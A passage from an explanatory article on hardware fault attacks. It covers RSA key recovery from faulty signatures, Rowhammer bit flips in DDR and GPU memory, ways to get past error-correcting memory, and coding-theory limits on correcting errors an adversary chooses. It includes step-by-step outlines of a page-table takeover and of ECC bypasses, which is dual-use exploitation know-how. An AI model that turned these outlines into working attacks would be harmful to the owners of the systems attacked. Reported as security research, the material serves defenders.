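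Weimer had to connect to each server himself, but Sullivan and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could get keys without contacting anyone. They recorded connections passing through the networks of two American universities and checked 2.7 billion signatures. Nearly 2,000 were invalid, and 11 of these, all from servers of the Chinese internet company Baidu, revealed a total of three private keys. In the recorded traffic, those keys protected 1.2 million connections to 1,121 internet addresses, so a fault in a few machines had compromised many others. Baidu said that hardware accelerators had been doing the signing. Sullivan and colleagues suspected from the pattern of failures that a single component was failing.

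*Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that an eavesdropper can recover an RSA key from a faulty signature in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. This had seemed impossible because the signed data includes a hash that depends on a secret shared by the two parties. But the padding is predictable, so only the hash is unknown, and for common key sizes it makes up a small part of the padded message. Lattice reduction, a mathematical technique, can then find the hash and the factor of N together. Among more than 590,000 invalid RSA signatures, over 4,900 revealed a key.

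| Study | What it examined | Faulty signatures that revealed a key | Different keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimer | 4.8 billion TLS connections | no total given | 272 |
| Sullivan and colleagues, recorded traffic | 2.7 billion TLS signatures | 11 | 3 |
| Ryan and colleagues | 5.2 billion SSH records | over 4,900 | 189 |

The natural fault rate still matters for an attacker who only waits for faults. If a fraction r of signatures contains a usable fault and he sees n signatures, he can expect n × r of them to reveal a key, so halving r would halve that number. In the university traffic, r was about four in a billion. He can compensate for a low rate by watching more traffic, which is easy for a government that monitors whole networks and hard for most others.

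He can't choose whose key he gets, either. If he watched a single server that makes a million signatures a day, he would wait about eight months for a usable fault at the average rate. That average is misleading because, as with memory modules, a few machines produce most of the faults and the majority produce none. Sullivan and colleagues tried to reproduce the fault by connecting 500,000 times to Baidu servers that had leaked a key. They got one invalid signature, and it didn't reveal the key.

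Besides recording traffic, Sullivan and colleagues analysed internet-wide scans and found another 127 keys, 73 of them in three weeks of scanning in 2022. Most of the recent keys whose source they could identify came from Cisco products for private networks. Some hosts leaked in multiple scans, but 56 of the keys appeared only once.

### Checking the signature before sending it

A computer can prevent these leaks by checking its own signature. Before releasing S, it calculates S^e mod N and compares the result with x. In the example with small numbers, it would get 71 instead of 5 and send an error message rather than the signature. The fault still occurs, but only the owner learns anything from it, namely that something is wrong with the machine.

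The check usually takes little computation. The most common public exponent is 65,537, and raising a number to that power takes only 17 multiplications. Signing with a 2,048-bit key takes as much work as several hundred multiplications of that size, even with the CRT shortcut, so the check should add only a few per cent to the signing time. Gutmann estimated a slowdown of up to 10% for cryptlib, but that figure covered a set of protections that users could switch on together.

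Even so, many programmers left the check out. When Weimer reviewed free cryptographic software, OpenSSL, GnuPG and Mozilla's NSS checked their signatures, but Go, libgcrypt, Nettle and PolarSSL did not. In cryptlib the check was off by default. Developers told him they had good reasons for omitting it, and some experts believed only smartcards still needed it. Within about a year, most of these libraries had added it. By 2022 every open-source library that Sullivan and colleagues examined had the check, though applications could switch it off in some of them. The remaining leaks seemed to come from proprietary products and hardware accelerators. Baidu solved its problem by adding the check in software.

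The key's safety also depends on what a program does after finding an error. NSS reports that signing failed. OpenSSL recalculates the signature without the CRT shortcut and sends the second result unchecked. One error in the second calculation doesn't reveal the key, but Weimer noted that several thousand might, if the hardware keeps failing in a suitable way.

Random padding is a separate protection. If the signer mixes an unpredictable number into the message before signing, the attacker doesn't know x and can't use Lenstra's formula. In the recorded traffic, the Baidu servers produced 11 invalid signatures with the old predictable padding, all of which revealed a key, and 26 with a randomized padding called PSS, none of which did. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, requires PSS for these signatures and also encrypts them, so an eavesdropper can't see them.

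Blinding, a related measure, doesn't prevent this attack. The signer multiplies the message by a random number before signing and removes the effect afterwards, which protects against attackers who time the calculation. But an error in one half of the calculation stays in that half, so the final signature is just as revealing.

### What formal proofs have established

*A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) mentions three objections to having a smartcard verify each signature with the public exponent e before releasing it. The card may not have e stored with the private key. If e is long, the check can double the computing time. And an attacker who has caused one fault in the signature can cause another in the comparison, so that the card accepts the wrong signature. If faults came only by chance, these two would occur together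 too rarely to worry about.

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, proposed a test that needs less computation and doesn't use e. The card picks a small random number r and calculates the two halves modulo p × r and q × r instead of p and q. Both results should leave the same remainder when divided by r. If they don't, a fault has occurred. With r = 3, the halves in the small example become 5 (modulo 21) and 26 (modulo 33), and both leave the remainder 2. If a fault changes the 5 to a 1, the remainders no longer match, but a change from 5 to 8 would go undetected because 8 also leaves the remainder 2. A random error passes this test about one time in three when r = 3, and about once in four billion times when r is 32 bits long.

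That last figure is again a probability for random errors. An attacker who knew r and could choose the exact size of the error would make it a multiple of r, and the test would never catch it. Few attackers have such fine control, but they don't need it, because Shamir's test doesn't cover the last step, in which the card combines the two halves. Boneh and colleagues had already warned that this step needed separate protection.

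Rauzy and Guilley wrote a program that looks for such gaps systematically. It represents the signing calculation as algebra, introduces faults into the intermediate values, and checks whether the output would reveal p or q. Each fault replaces a value with zero or an arbitrary number, either permanently or for a single use. The program found many successful attacks on unprotected RSA-CRT and on Shamir's version. A more elaborate version by Aumüller and colleagues, which also checks the combining step, resisted every attack that used only one fault. With two faults, it was secure only against the weaker kind of attacker its designers had assumed.

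In *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack* (2014), Rauzy and Guilley examined a countermeasure that Vigilant had published in 2008. Coron and colleagues had reported three weaknesses in it in 2010 and proposed repairs. Rauzy and Guilley confirmed that the original was broken, but less badly than Coron and colleagues had thought, because two of the weaknesses came from a speed optimization that the original didn't contain. The third weakness was in the original's final check, which used N twice. If a fault corrupted p or q before the card multiplied them to get N, the wrong value cancelled out and the check passed. Rauzy and Guilley proved that the repaired version resists the Bellcore attack under their fault model, and that two of its nine checks were unnecessary.

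## How Rowhammer made memory errors findable and repeatable

An attacker who wants an RSA-CRT key needs little control over the fault, but few targets are that easy. Most bit flips in a computer's memory change nothing important or just crash a program, so an attacker who wants more than a crash has to flip a particular bit of particular data. Govindavajhala and Appel's heat lamp couldn't do this because it flipped bits at random. Rowhammer can flip the same bits repeatedly, using only software.

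### How opening a row disturbs its neighbours

Each time the memory controller opens or closes a row of DRAM, the changing voltage on the row's wire slightly disturbs the rows on either side, and some of their cells leak charge faster than usual. If a program opens the same row often enough before the next refresh, some neighbouring cells lose so much charge that their bits flip, even if the program never accesses those rows.

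In a 2014 study, Kim and colleagues traced the errors to the opening and closing of rows. Errors appeared when they repeatedly opened, read and closed a row, but not when they opened it once and read it many times. They could not see what happened inside the chips, but suggested that the changing voltage might partly open the neighbouring row for an instant, speed up leakage through stray connections between cells, or push charge carriers into the next row. At least one large manufacturer confirmed these as potential causes.

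Ordinary programs rarely hammer a row because the processor keeps recently used data in a fast cache, so a second read of the same address usually doesn't reach the DRAM. The program that Kim and his colleagues wrote repeatedly read one address in each of two rows that share a row buffer, removing both from the cache each time. This forced the controller to keep closing one row and opening the other. None of the program's instructions required special privileges. It flipped 22,871 bits in a two-gigabyte module on a computer with an Intel Haswell processor, and 59 on a computer with an AMD Piledriver processor, which accessed memory about half as fast.

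Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb each other, and they tested for it. One such test, also called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times and checks the cells nearby, but a thousand writes were far too few to reveal Rowhammer.

### Errors in 110 of 129 modules

The team tested 129 DDR3 modules made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014. They connected the modules to FPGA boards, whose programmable circuits let them control exactly when each row opened and closed. A heater kept the modules at 50 °C. The researchers filled each module with alternating rows of zeros and ones, then opened the same row every 55 nanoseconds for at least a full refresh period. After doing this to every row, they looked for changed bits. They then repeated the test with the zeros and ones swapped.

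The researchers found errors in 110 of the 129 modules, including every module from 2012 and 2013. Most of the 19 without errors were among the oldest from their manufacturers, which fits the explanation that smaller and more tightly packed cells are easier to disturb. In the worst case, about one cell in 1,700 was a victim cell, meaning its bit flipped when the researchers hammered a nearby row.

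Errors appeared after as few as 139,000 openings of a row. At one opening every 55 nanoseconds, this takes less than eight milliseconds, about an eighth of the time between refreshes. Most errors were in the two rows with addresses just before and just after the hammered row's, so an attacker who knows which row he is opening has a good idea where the errors will be.

### The same cells fail each time

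Kim and colleagues ran the test ten times on one section of each of three modules, which they chose because they had some of the highest error counts. In the first module, an average round produced 1.31 million errors among about 2.1 billion cells. If the errors had struck at random, any two rounds would have had about

(1.31 million)² / 2.1 billion ≈ 800

victim cells in common, and almost certainly no cell would have failed in all ten. In fact, 1.48 million cells failed at least once, and 78.3% of these failed every time. In the other two modules, 74.4% and 73.2% of the victim cells failed in every round. Only 3% to 5% failed just once.

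An attacker can therefore look for a useful flip in his own memory, note its location, and expect the same cell to flip later when it holds someone else's data. He also learns which way the bit will change, because nearly every victim cell flips in only one direction. A charged cell flips by losing its charge, and whether charge represents a one or a zero depends on how the manufacturer built that part of the chip.

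Three modules with unusually many errors are a small sample, but later attackers relied on repeatable flips in other machines. Repeatability helps the manufacturer less than the attacker, because some victim cells fail only occasionally. The researchers thought finding every victim cell in a module could take several days or more, whereas an attacker can stop at the first useful one.

Most victim cells are not the cells that leak fastest on their own. To find those naturally weak cells, the team filled the same three modules with data and left them without refreshes for ten seconds. About a million cells in each module lost their data, but only 700, 220 and 19 of these were also victim cells. If the two kinds of weakness were unrelated, chance alone would produce overlaps of roughly 600, 150 and 10, only slightly smaller than the real ones. In each module, fewer than one victim cell in a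 thousand was among the naturally weak cells.

Heat had little effect on the victim cells. A cell normally holds its data for about half as long when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Raising the temperature from 50 to 70 °C increased the number of Rowhammer errors by 10% in one module and changed it by less than 2% in the other two. An engineer who knew which cells were most likely to fail from heat or age would still know very little about which ones an attacker could flip.

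### Turning a flip into control of the computer

Kim and his colleagues believed that a malicious program might be able to take over a computer this way, but they left it to others to try. A 2015 post by Seaborn and Dullien on the blog of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, described two working attacks.

The first attack was on Native Client, a system that runs untrusted machine code after checking that it contains only safe instructions. The attack program filled 250 megabytes with copies of a permitted sequence of instructions, then hammered random pairs of rows. A single flip in the right place could make the sequence jump to an address that the check would have forbidden. About 13% of the possible flips were useful, compared with 70% in the attack on the Java virtual machine, but the program could read its own code, recognize a useless flip, and keep hammering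 until it got a useful one. Google then changed Native Client to reject the instruction that removes data from the cache.

The second attack, on Linux, was harder to prevent because Linux cannot stop ordinary programs from using that instruction. It targets the page tables, in which the operating system records the physical location of each block, or page, of a program's memory. A program isn't allowed to change its own page tables, since it could then give itself access to any memory in the computer. The attacker can't choose which memory cells are vulnerable, but he can influence what the operating system stores in them:

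1. The program takes a large block of memory and hammers pairs of rows in it until a bit flips.
2. It checks whether a flip in that position would be useful. In a 64-bit page table entry, bit 12 is the lowest bit of the page's physical number, so changing it gives the number of another real page. Bit 51 is the highest, and setting it gives a number beyond the end of the computer's memory. If the flip is in a useless position, the program looks for another.
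3. It returns the page with the vulnerable cell to the operating system, and makes the system create so many page tables that they fill most of the memory. One of them will probably occupy the returned page.
4. It hammers the same rows again. The bit flips, and an entry in that page table now points to the wrong page. As most of the memory is full of the program's page tables, the wrong page is probably one of these.
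5. The program can now write to one of its own page tables, and through it to all of the computer's memory.

If a step fails, the program can try again. Filling three gigabytes with page tables took only about three seconds on the test machine. Seaborn and Dullien tested the attack on a computer where few other programs were competing for memory, and said that a busy one might require more work. They also didn't know how many computers were vulnerable. Only some of the laptops they tried had bit flips.

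The Java attack also filled memory with copies of useful data, because the attacker did not know where the next error would occur. In the Rowhammer attack, the attacker already knows which bit will flip and in which direction. He fills memory to make it likely that the operating system puts a page table on the vulnerable cell, and that the changed entry then points to another page table.

### Changing someone else's public key

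Flip Feng Shui, a 2016 attack, used Rowhammer against another customer's data on the same server. It exploited memory deduplication to compromise cryptographic code (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, *GPUHammer*, 2025). Deduplication saves space on servers that run virtual machines for several customers by keeping one copy of a memory page when two machines have identical pages. If either machine later writes to the page, the server first makes a separate copy.

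Suppose the victim's machine stores the public keys of people who may log in. Public keys aren't secret, so the attacker can create an identical page and place it on a vulnerable cell. If the server merges the two pages and keeps the attacker's, he can hammer the neighbouring rows and flip a bit in a key. Rowhammer changes the page without writing to it, so the server doesn't make a separate copy, and the victim's machine goes on using the altered key.

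Flipping one bit of an RSA public key's modulus, N, produces a different number, N′, which is usually not the product of two large primes. N′ may have several small factors, and if dividing them out leaves a single large prime, the attacker has factored N′ completely. He can then calculate a private key that matches N′ and log in as the user.

The small key from the RSA example had N = 77 and e = 7. In binary, 77 is 1001101. Flipping the fourth bit from the right gives 1000101, or 69, which is 3 × 23. The attacker then needs a number d′ that leaves the remainder 1 when he multiplies it by 7 and divides by (3 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 44. That number is 19. To sign the message 5, he calculates

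5¹⁹ mod 69 = 53

and the victim's machine accepts the signature because 53⁷ mod 69 = 5.

With a real key, only some flips produce a number the attacker can factor. He can factor a number completely if he can find all its prime factors except the largest. If he can find factors of up to k digits, this works for roughly 1.78 × k / n of large n-digit numbers. A 2,048-bit number has 617 digits, so if he can find factors of up to 30 digits, the fraction is about 9%, and he could expect around 180 of the 2,048 possible flips to work. Because he knows the public key, he can work out which ones before he begins hammering, then look for a vulnerable cell in a matching position.

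If a stray particle had flipped one of these bits, the real user could not have logged in, and somebody would have replaced the damaged key. The same fault gives the attacker access only because he knows the new number and has already factored it.

### Defences in DDR4 and DDR5

Bits in newer chips flip after fewer row openings. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the minimum fell from 139,000 openings in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory common in phones.

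Refreshing memory more often prevents the errors but leaves less time for other work. For the worst of the DDR3 modules that Kim and his colleagues tested, the controller would have had to refresh each row every 8.2 milliseconds instead of every 64. Refreshing would then have taken 11% to 35% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 4.5% before.

Manufacturers instead added a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR), which tracks a small number of rows and refreshes the neighbours of any that a program opens suspiciously often. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains how an attack called TRRespass got around this by hammering several rows at once, since TRR misses some if there are more than it can track. Further attacks, such as Blacksmith, used more efficient hammering patterns.

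DDR5 was more resistant. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) worked out how DDR5's version of TRR decides which rows to protect. It found far fewer gaps than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack program has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes. Earlier programs couldn't do this, but the new one detects when it has missed a refresh and adjusts its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices tested. On a computer with default settings, it obtained root access, which gives full control of the system, in as little as 109 seconds.

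SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that all 15 devices came from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer. The result is therefore strong evidence about that company's chips but little evidence about other manufacturers'. SC Media reported that 73% of the devices were vulnerable to an attack on another virtual machine's RSA keys, and 33% to one that alters sudo, a program that gives Linux users administrator rights. These percentages correspond to 11 and 5 devices. Each attack requires bit flips in different positions, and some devices presumably had no suitable ones.

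The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers expected existing chips to remain vulnerable for many years because manufacturers can't update them. The researchers recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped the flips on their test systems. Google, which took part in the work on Phoenix, is promoting a new standard called PRAC. A chip with PRAC counts the openings of every row and alerts the system if there are too many, so an attacker can't avoid detection by opening many rows at once. But DDR5 systems in use at the time did not support PRAC.

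### Attacks on graphics processors

Machine-learning software mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs), many of which use GDDR6 memory. This memory is harder to attack in some ways, because each access takes about four times as long as on an ordinary processor and refreshes are more frequent, so a simple attack program can't open rows fast enough. Lin and colleagues used many threads at once to open rows nearly 500,000 times per refresh period, five times as many as a single thread could.

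On an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU, the researchers hammered four banks (sections of memory that each have a row buffer) and found eight bits that flipped. Flips appeared consistently when they hammered 17 or more rows together, but never with 16 or fewer, so they concluded that the chip's defence could track at most 16 rows. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but couldn't tell whether the memory was sturdier or their hammering patterns didn't suit it. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025. The company confirmed it and recommended switching on error-correcting memory, which would have repaired all eight flips.

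Eight flips may not sound like much of a threat. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found vastly more on the same model of GPU. They compare their results with those of GPUHammer and three later attacks:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

The earlier attacks opened the rows next to their victims about as often as the decoy rows that distract TRR. Repeating an access more often didn't help, because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests from the same group of threads into one. GPUThor prevents this by spreading its requests over different groups. The GPUThor paper also shows that the chip does protective refreshes only about once every 72 refresh intervals. The attack hammers hard between these refreshes and opens only decoys when one is due.

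With these changes, the program opened the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did, yet produced about 7,000 times as many flips. Presumably, many cells needed only slightly more hammering than the older attack could deliver.

Individual cards differ, which could explain part of the gap between attacks in the table. But Lin and colleagues also used both methods on the same four GPUs to take control of their page tables, with error correction off. On the A6000, the older method took almost 22 hours, most of it spent looking for a usable flip, while GPUThor took just over a minute. The figure of 16 flips per gigabyte depended at least as much on how well the attackers knew the GPU as on the quality of its memory, so a security engineer who saw it in 2025 might have wrongly concluded that the A6000 was fairly safe.

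The team also took over a computer through an A6000 with error correction switched on. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company asked them to keep the findings secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The attack flipped bits on all four workstation GPU models they tested from the A6000's generation, but not on the newer GDDR6 GPUs they tried or on GPUs with GDDR6X or HBM memory.

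### Why the choice of bit matters in a neural network

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, and a bit flip can damage one weight much more than another. Lin and colleagues used their flips to test this on five well-known image classifiers. The networks stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. Leaving aside zero and a few special values, the size of a weight is

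2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where E is the exponent and M is the mantissa, each read as a whole number.

A weight of about 0.039 has an E of 10 and an M of 256. Flipping the lowest bit of the mantissa from zero to one changes the weight by only 0.00003. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent raises E from 10 to 26 and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.039 becomes 2,560. Every weight smaller than 2 has a zero in that position, so a cell that flips from zero to one can do this to almost any weight in a typical network.

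In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, with error correction off. The attacker first found a vulnerable cell in his own memory, then released that piece of memory just before the victim loaded a network. The victim's software reused it immediately, and one of the network's weights ended up on the vulnerable cell. The researchers tried 50 different placements for each network, which took about half an hour, and recorded the worst result. They did this with four cells:

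| Bit the cell flipped | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit (first cell) | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit (second cell) | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Seventh-lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The networks choose among 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. In all four cases, the attack flipped one bit per network on the same GPU. Even the worst of 50 placements did almost no damage when the flip was in the mantissa. When it was in the highest exponent bit, it took an average of eight placements to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy, at least for the cell where the paper reports this figure.

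A random flip can also ruin a network. In an earlier simulation that Lin and colleagues cite, almost half of the weights were vulnerable to a flip in the highest exponent bit, which a random flip would hit one time in 16. If no other bit mattered, about one random flip in 32 would do serious damage, compared with almost one in two for an attacker who always hits that bit. This roughly 16-fold advantage is modest compared with being able to cause a flip at will and move the network until the flip lands on a vulnerable weight.

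The attack didn't work on networks that store each weight in 32 bits, because none of the eight flips was in the right position. The researchers thought they would probably find a suitable flip if they searched for longer. The search should be short with GPUThor, which found 114,488 flips per gigabyte. If those flips are spread evenly over the 32 positions in a weight, and half of them go from zero to one, every gigabyte has about 1,800 suitable cells.

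## Why redundancy and error correction weaken against chosen faults

Most of these Rowhammer attacks need only one flipped bit, and error-correcting memory repairs single flips. To get past it, an attacker has to flip at least two bits in the same word, which almost never happens by accident. In the earlier example, where each bit flips with a probability of one in a billion, only about one damaged word in 28 million has two flips.

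### How hammering makes double errors common

Kim and colleagues counted the victim cells in each 64-bit word of three 2 GB DDR3 modules. In the most vulnerable module, 184,122 of about 268 million words had two or more victim cells. SECDED cannot correct two wrong bits in a word and may not detect three or more, so errors could have gone undetected in the 2,266 words with at least three victim cells.

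The researchers found no pattern in where the victim cells lay. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, supports this. The module had about 10.08 million victim cells, an average of λ = 0.0376 per word. If the cells are scattered independently, the number of words with k victim cells should be about

2²⁸ × e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

which is the Poisson distribution multiplied by the number of words.

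| Victim cells in a word | Words found | Words expected if cells are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | 9,708,700 |
| 2 | 181,856 | 182,300 |
| 3 | 2,248 | 2,280 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 |

The formula predicts about 13,050 and 37 words with two victim cells for the other two modules, and the researchers found 13,638 and 42. Independence describes the location of Rowhammer errors well, though it is a poor assumption for natural memory faults, which cluster in a few bad rows and chips. SECDED can't correct every damaged word here because there were so many victim cells that one damaged word in 54 had more than one.

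The table counts cells that can flip, not flips that happened at the same time. It combines two test runs with opposite data. But a cell can flip only when it holds charge, so two victim cells in a word of random data could both flip only about a quarter of the time. Flips also depend on the surrounding data, and filling part of this module with identical bits produced about a twelfth as many errors as filling it with alternating rows of zeros and ones. If something reads the word between the two flips, the controller repairs the first before the second happens. An attacker who couldn't control the data would therefore get fewer double errors than the table suggests.

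Newer memory shows the same pattern. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues flipped 57,247 bits in four banks of an A6000 graphics processor. NVIDIA's code appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes, and these banks contain about 33.6 million of them. If the flips were independent, about 49 blocks would have had two flips, and they found 53. On the more vulnerable A5000, the same calculation predicts 264 such blocks and they found 306, perhaps because some banks were weaker than others.

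The older GPUHammer method produced only 22 flips in four banks of the A6000, and the chance that any two shared a block was about seven in a million. GPUThor caused 2,600 times as many flips. The expected number of double flips, meaning two in the same block, grows with the square of the number of flips, so it increased about seven million times. Engineers rely on this squared relationship when they make single errors rarer, but an attacker who makes them more common benefits from it just as much.

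### Finding the right combination of flips

A double flip is not enough for most attacks. If the controller detects an error it cannot correct, the computer usually crashes, so an attacker who hammers at random will probably shut the machine down. He needs to find a combination of flips that the code will miss or repair wrongly, without causing a crash during the search.

In *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019), Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues showed how to do this on DDR3 servers with an attack called ECCploit. They first worked out the undisclosed codes in several AMD and Intel processors. The attack then looks for one vulnerable bit at a time. A read takes longer when the controller corrects an error, so the attacker can tell that a bit flipped even though the returned data is correct.

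The attacker also needs to keep other bits in the word from flipping while he searches for vulnerable ones. Cojocar and colleagues found that a bit flipped only when the bits directly above and below it, in the hammered rows, held the opposite value. He can therefore enable or prevent each flip through the data he writes in those rows. During the search, he enables only one possible flip per word, which the controller can safely correct. Once he has a list of vulnerable bits, he calculates which combinations of flips the code won't detect and enables all the flips in one of them at once.

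The measured search time on one Intel machine depended on what the attacker could see. Some systems don't crash immediately after an uncorrectable error, so the attacker can see the flips directly. Otherwise he has to rely on timing, which is slower if he can time only whole rows.

| Conditions | First combination usable against page tables | All 265 combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| No error correction | under 2 seconds | at most 1 minute |
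| Flips directly visible | 19 minutes | 4 hours |
| Timing of individual words | 12 hours | 6 days |
| Timing of whole rows | 4 days | 8 weeks |

In the worst case for the attacker, error correction made the full search about 80,000 times as long. That is a real obstacle for someone with an hour on a shared machine, but less of one for a customer who rents part of a server for months, because the search doesn't disturb anyone and he only has to do it once. The attack itself then took seconds or minutes, much as it would without error correction. The combinations found in the search were good enough to repeat the attack on public keys, and the researchers factored an altered version of 37% of the 2,048-bit keys they tried.

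### When the repair completes the attack

DDR4 servers have stronger error-correcting codes and a defence against hammering, and for several years nobody published a complete attack on them. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Intel servers with SK Hynix memory. With error correction off, they could flip bits on a server in 24 of their 30 modules.

The Intel code protects 512 bits of data with 64 check bits. The researchers found 1,186 sets of four bits that, when flipped, turn one valid word into another, so the controller detects no error. Since there are about 4.5 billion ways to choose four bits out of 576, four random flips would match one of these sets about once in 3.8 million times. An attacker can look up the sets but still needs memory in which all four bits are vulnerable, and the modules had fewer than one such place per gigabyte on average.

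The attack exploits a feature that lets the server survive the loss of a whole memory chip. The controller can repair any number of wrong bits if they all come from one chip. Suppose that flipping a set of four bits would turn the stored word into another valid word, and that two of those bits are in chip A, one is in chip B and one is in chip C. The attacker flips only the bits in B and C. The damaged word now differs from the wrong word only in chip A, so the controller treats A as the broken chip and flips the remaining two bits itself.

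When faults are random, this is the sensible repair, because one broken chip is much more likely than simultaneous errors in two others. But it means the attacker needs only two flips instead of four, and most of the modules had thousands of suitable pairs per gigabyte. In the field data on DDR4, the same kind of protection had left no uncorrectable faults within a single chip.

On an idle server, the attack took about 2.5 hours to produce a visible bit flip, and none of ten runs crashed the machine. When another program was running, the attack took about ten hours, and half the runs ended in a crash. Kamadan and colleagues then altered RSA public keys in memory, and the server accepted signatures that the real key had not produced.

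DDR5 chips contain an additional error-correcting code, mainly to hide small manufacturing defects. The ETH Zürich researchers who worked on Phoenix said that this code "does not stop RowHammer", The Hacker News reported. According to Intel's *Rowhammer*, the code is not sufficient alone, and any error-correcting design has a limit.

### What error correction still does for the defender

Lin and colleagues repeated their attack on the A6000 with error correction on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, about one an hour. The GPU failed to detect one triple flip and made it worse by changing a fourth bit. Finding a usable combination without causing a crash took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. With error correction off, the entire attack had taken about a minute.

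Even a detected error could be useful to the attacker. The GPU kept running programs for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error, and the attack needed less than one millisecond to gain administrator rights. This worked only when the IOMMU, a common protection that limits which memory devices can access, was switched off. The undetected triple flip also worked with the IOMMU on.

The GPU also has spare rows as a form of redundancy. After an uncorrectable error, it permanently replaces the affected row, so the attacker can no longer use the location he just found. But each bank has only eight spares. The researchers used up one bank's spares within 18 hours. After that, the GPU could not replace faulty rows in that bank, so the attacker could repeat any new errors there. The ninth error also marks the card as defective, so a dishonest owner could hammer his own GPU to get a free replacement.

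On this type of GPU, each detected error stops every program until somebody resets the GPU, so an attacker who only wants to cause trouble doesn't need to find the right combination. Lin and colleagues estimate that if a cloud server takes about 20 minutes to recover, one error an hour would keep it out of service for nearly a quarter of the time.

Error correction gives the defender a warning. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that searching for usable flips triggers errors that the system can detect, and the servers that Kamadan and colleagues attacked logged the corrected errors. A sudden run of corrected errors in neighbouring rows should look suspicious, if somebody reads the log and doesn't attribute them to an ageing module. *Copy-on-Flip* presents a software defence that uses ordinary ECC memory to protect against attacks like ECCploit. An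 operating system that moves data elsewhere after the first corrected error can deprive the attacker of each location as he finds it. This protection depends on how quickly the system reacts, not on double errors being rare.

### Random and worst-case errors

Errors are harder to correct when an adversary chooses their positions. Suppose a 1,000-bit message is stored by writing every bit three times, and is read by taking a majority vote on each group of three. If ten of the 3,000 bits flip at random, the chance that two of them fall in the same group and corrupt the message is about 3%. An adversary who chooses which bits to flip can corrupt the message by flipping just two in the same group.

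A code's guarantees depend on its distance, the smallest number of bits in which any two valid words differ. Cojocar and colleagues give the standard rule that a code with distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors, or correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down, wherever they fall. A long code can do much better than this against random errors.

Two valid words of 1,000 bits might differ in 500 places. If 30% of the bits flip at random, about 150 of the 300 flips fall in those 500 places. The other 350 places still match the original word, so the receiver can easily tell which word was sent. An adversary who can flip 300 bits puts all the flips where the words differ. Only 200 of the 500 places then match the original, so the receiver picks the wrong word.

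Claude Shannon worked out the limit for random errors in 1948. If each bit flips independently with probability p, a long enough code can carry almost

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of message per stored bit, with as small a risk of error as its designer likes. For p = 0.3 this comes to about 0.12. The code is inefficient but it works, and the limit stays above zero until half of the bits flip.

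When an adversary can flip any 30% of the bits, the receiver can be sure of the message only if every two valid words differ in more than 60% of their positions. If two valid words were closer, the adversary could flip half of the bits where they differ and leave a word equally close to both.

A counting argument called the Plotkin bound shows that very few words can be so far apart. Suppose the code has M valid words. If k of them have a one in a certain position, then k(M − k) pairs differ there, which is at most M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in all, so an average pair differs in at most a fraction

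M / (2(M − 1))

of the positions. This exceeds 0.6 only if M is less than 6. However long the words are, the code can have no more than five of them. With 10,000 stored bits, the limit for random errors is about 1,190 bits of message. If an adversary places the same number of errors, it is less than three bits.

If fewer than 25% of the bits are wrong, some codes can correct the errors wherever they fall and still use a fixed fraction of their bits for the message. At exactly 25%, the number of valid codewords can grow only in proportion to their length, so the fraction of stored bits that carries the message shrinks toward zero as codewords get longer.

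These limits apply when the adversary knows the code and the stored word, and the receiver must settle on a single message. A receiver who accepts a short list of candidates can cope with more errors, and keeping a secret from the adversary can also help.

Attacks on memory need far fewer errors than this, since two flips in a 72-bit word affect less than 3% of its bits. They succeed because memory codes have small distances, and a stronger code would make them harder. In the module that Kim and colleagues found most vulnerable, words with three victim cells were about 80 times rarer than words with two, and words with four were 125 times rarer than words with three. A code that corrected any three errors would have left only 18 vulnerable words out of 268 million, but an attacker may need only one.

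### Copies with the same flaw

Designers also use redundancy on a larger scale by running several computers and taking a majority vote. If three machines each give a wrong answer once in 1,000 requests, and their failures are independent, at least two will be wrong on about three requests in a million.

This calculation can be badly wrong even for accidental bugs if all three machines run the same program, because the machines will fail on the same requests. An attacker who knows one such request can send it at any time. Replacing a failed machine with a spare may not help either. McDermott and colleagues note that this kind of defence assumes the attack doesn't change to match the new arrangement.

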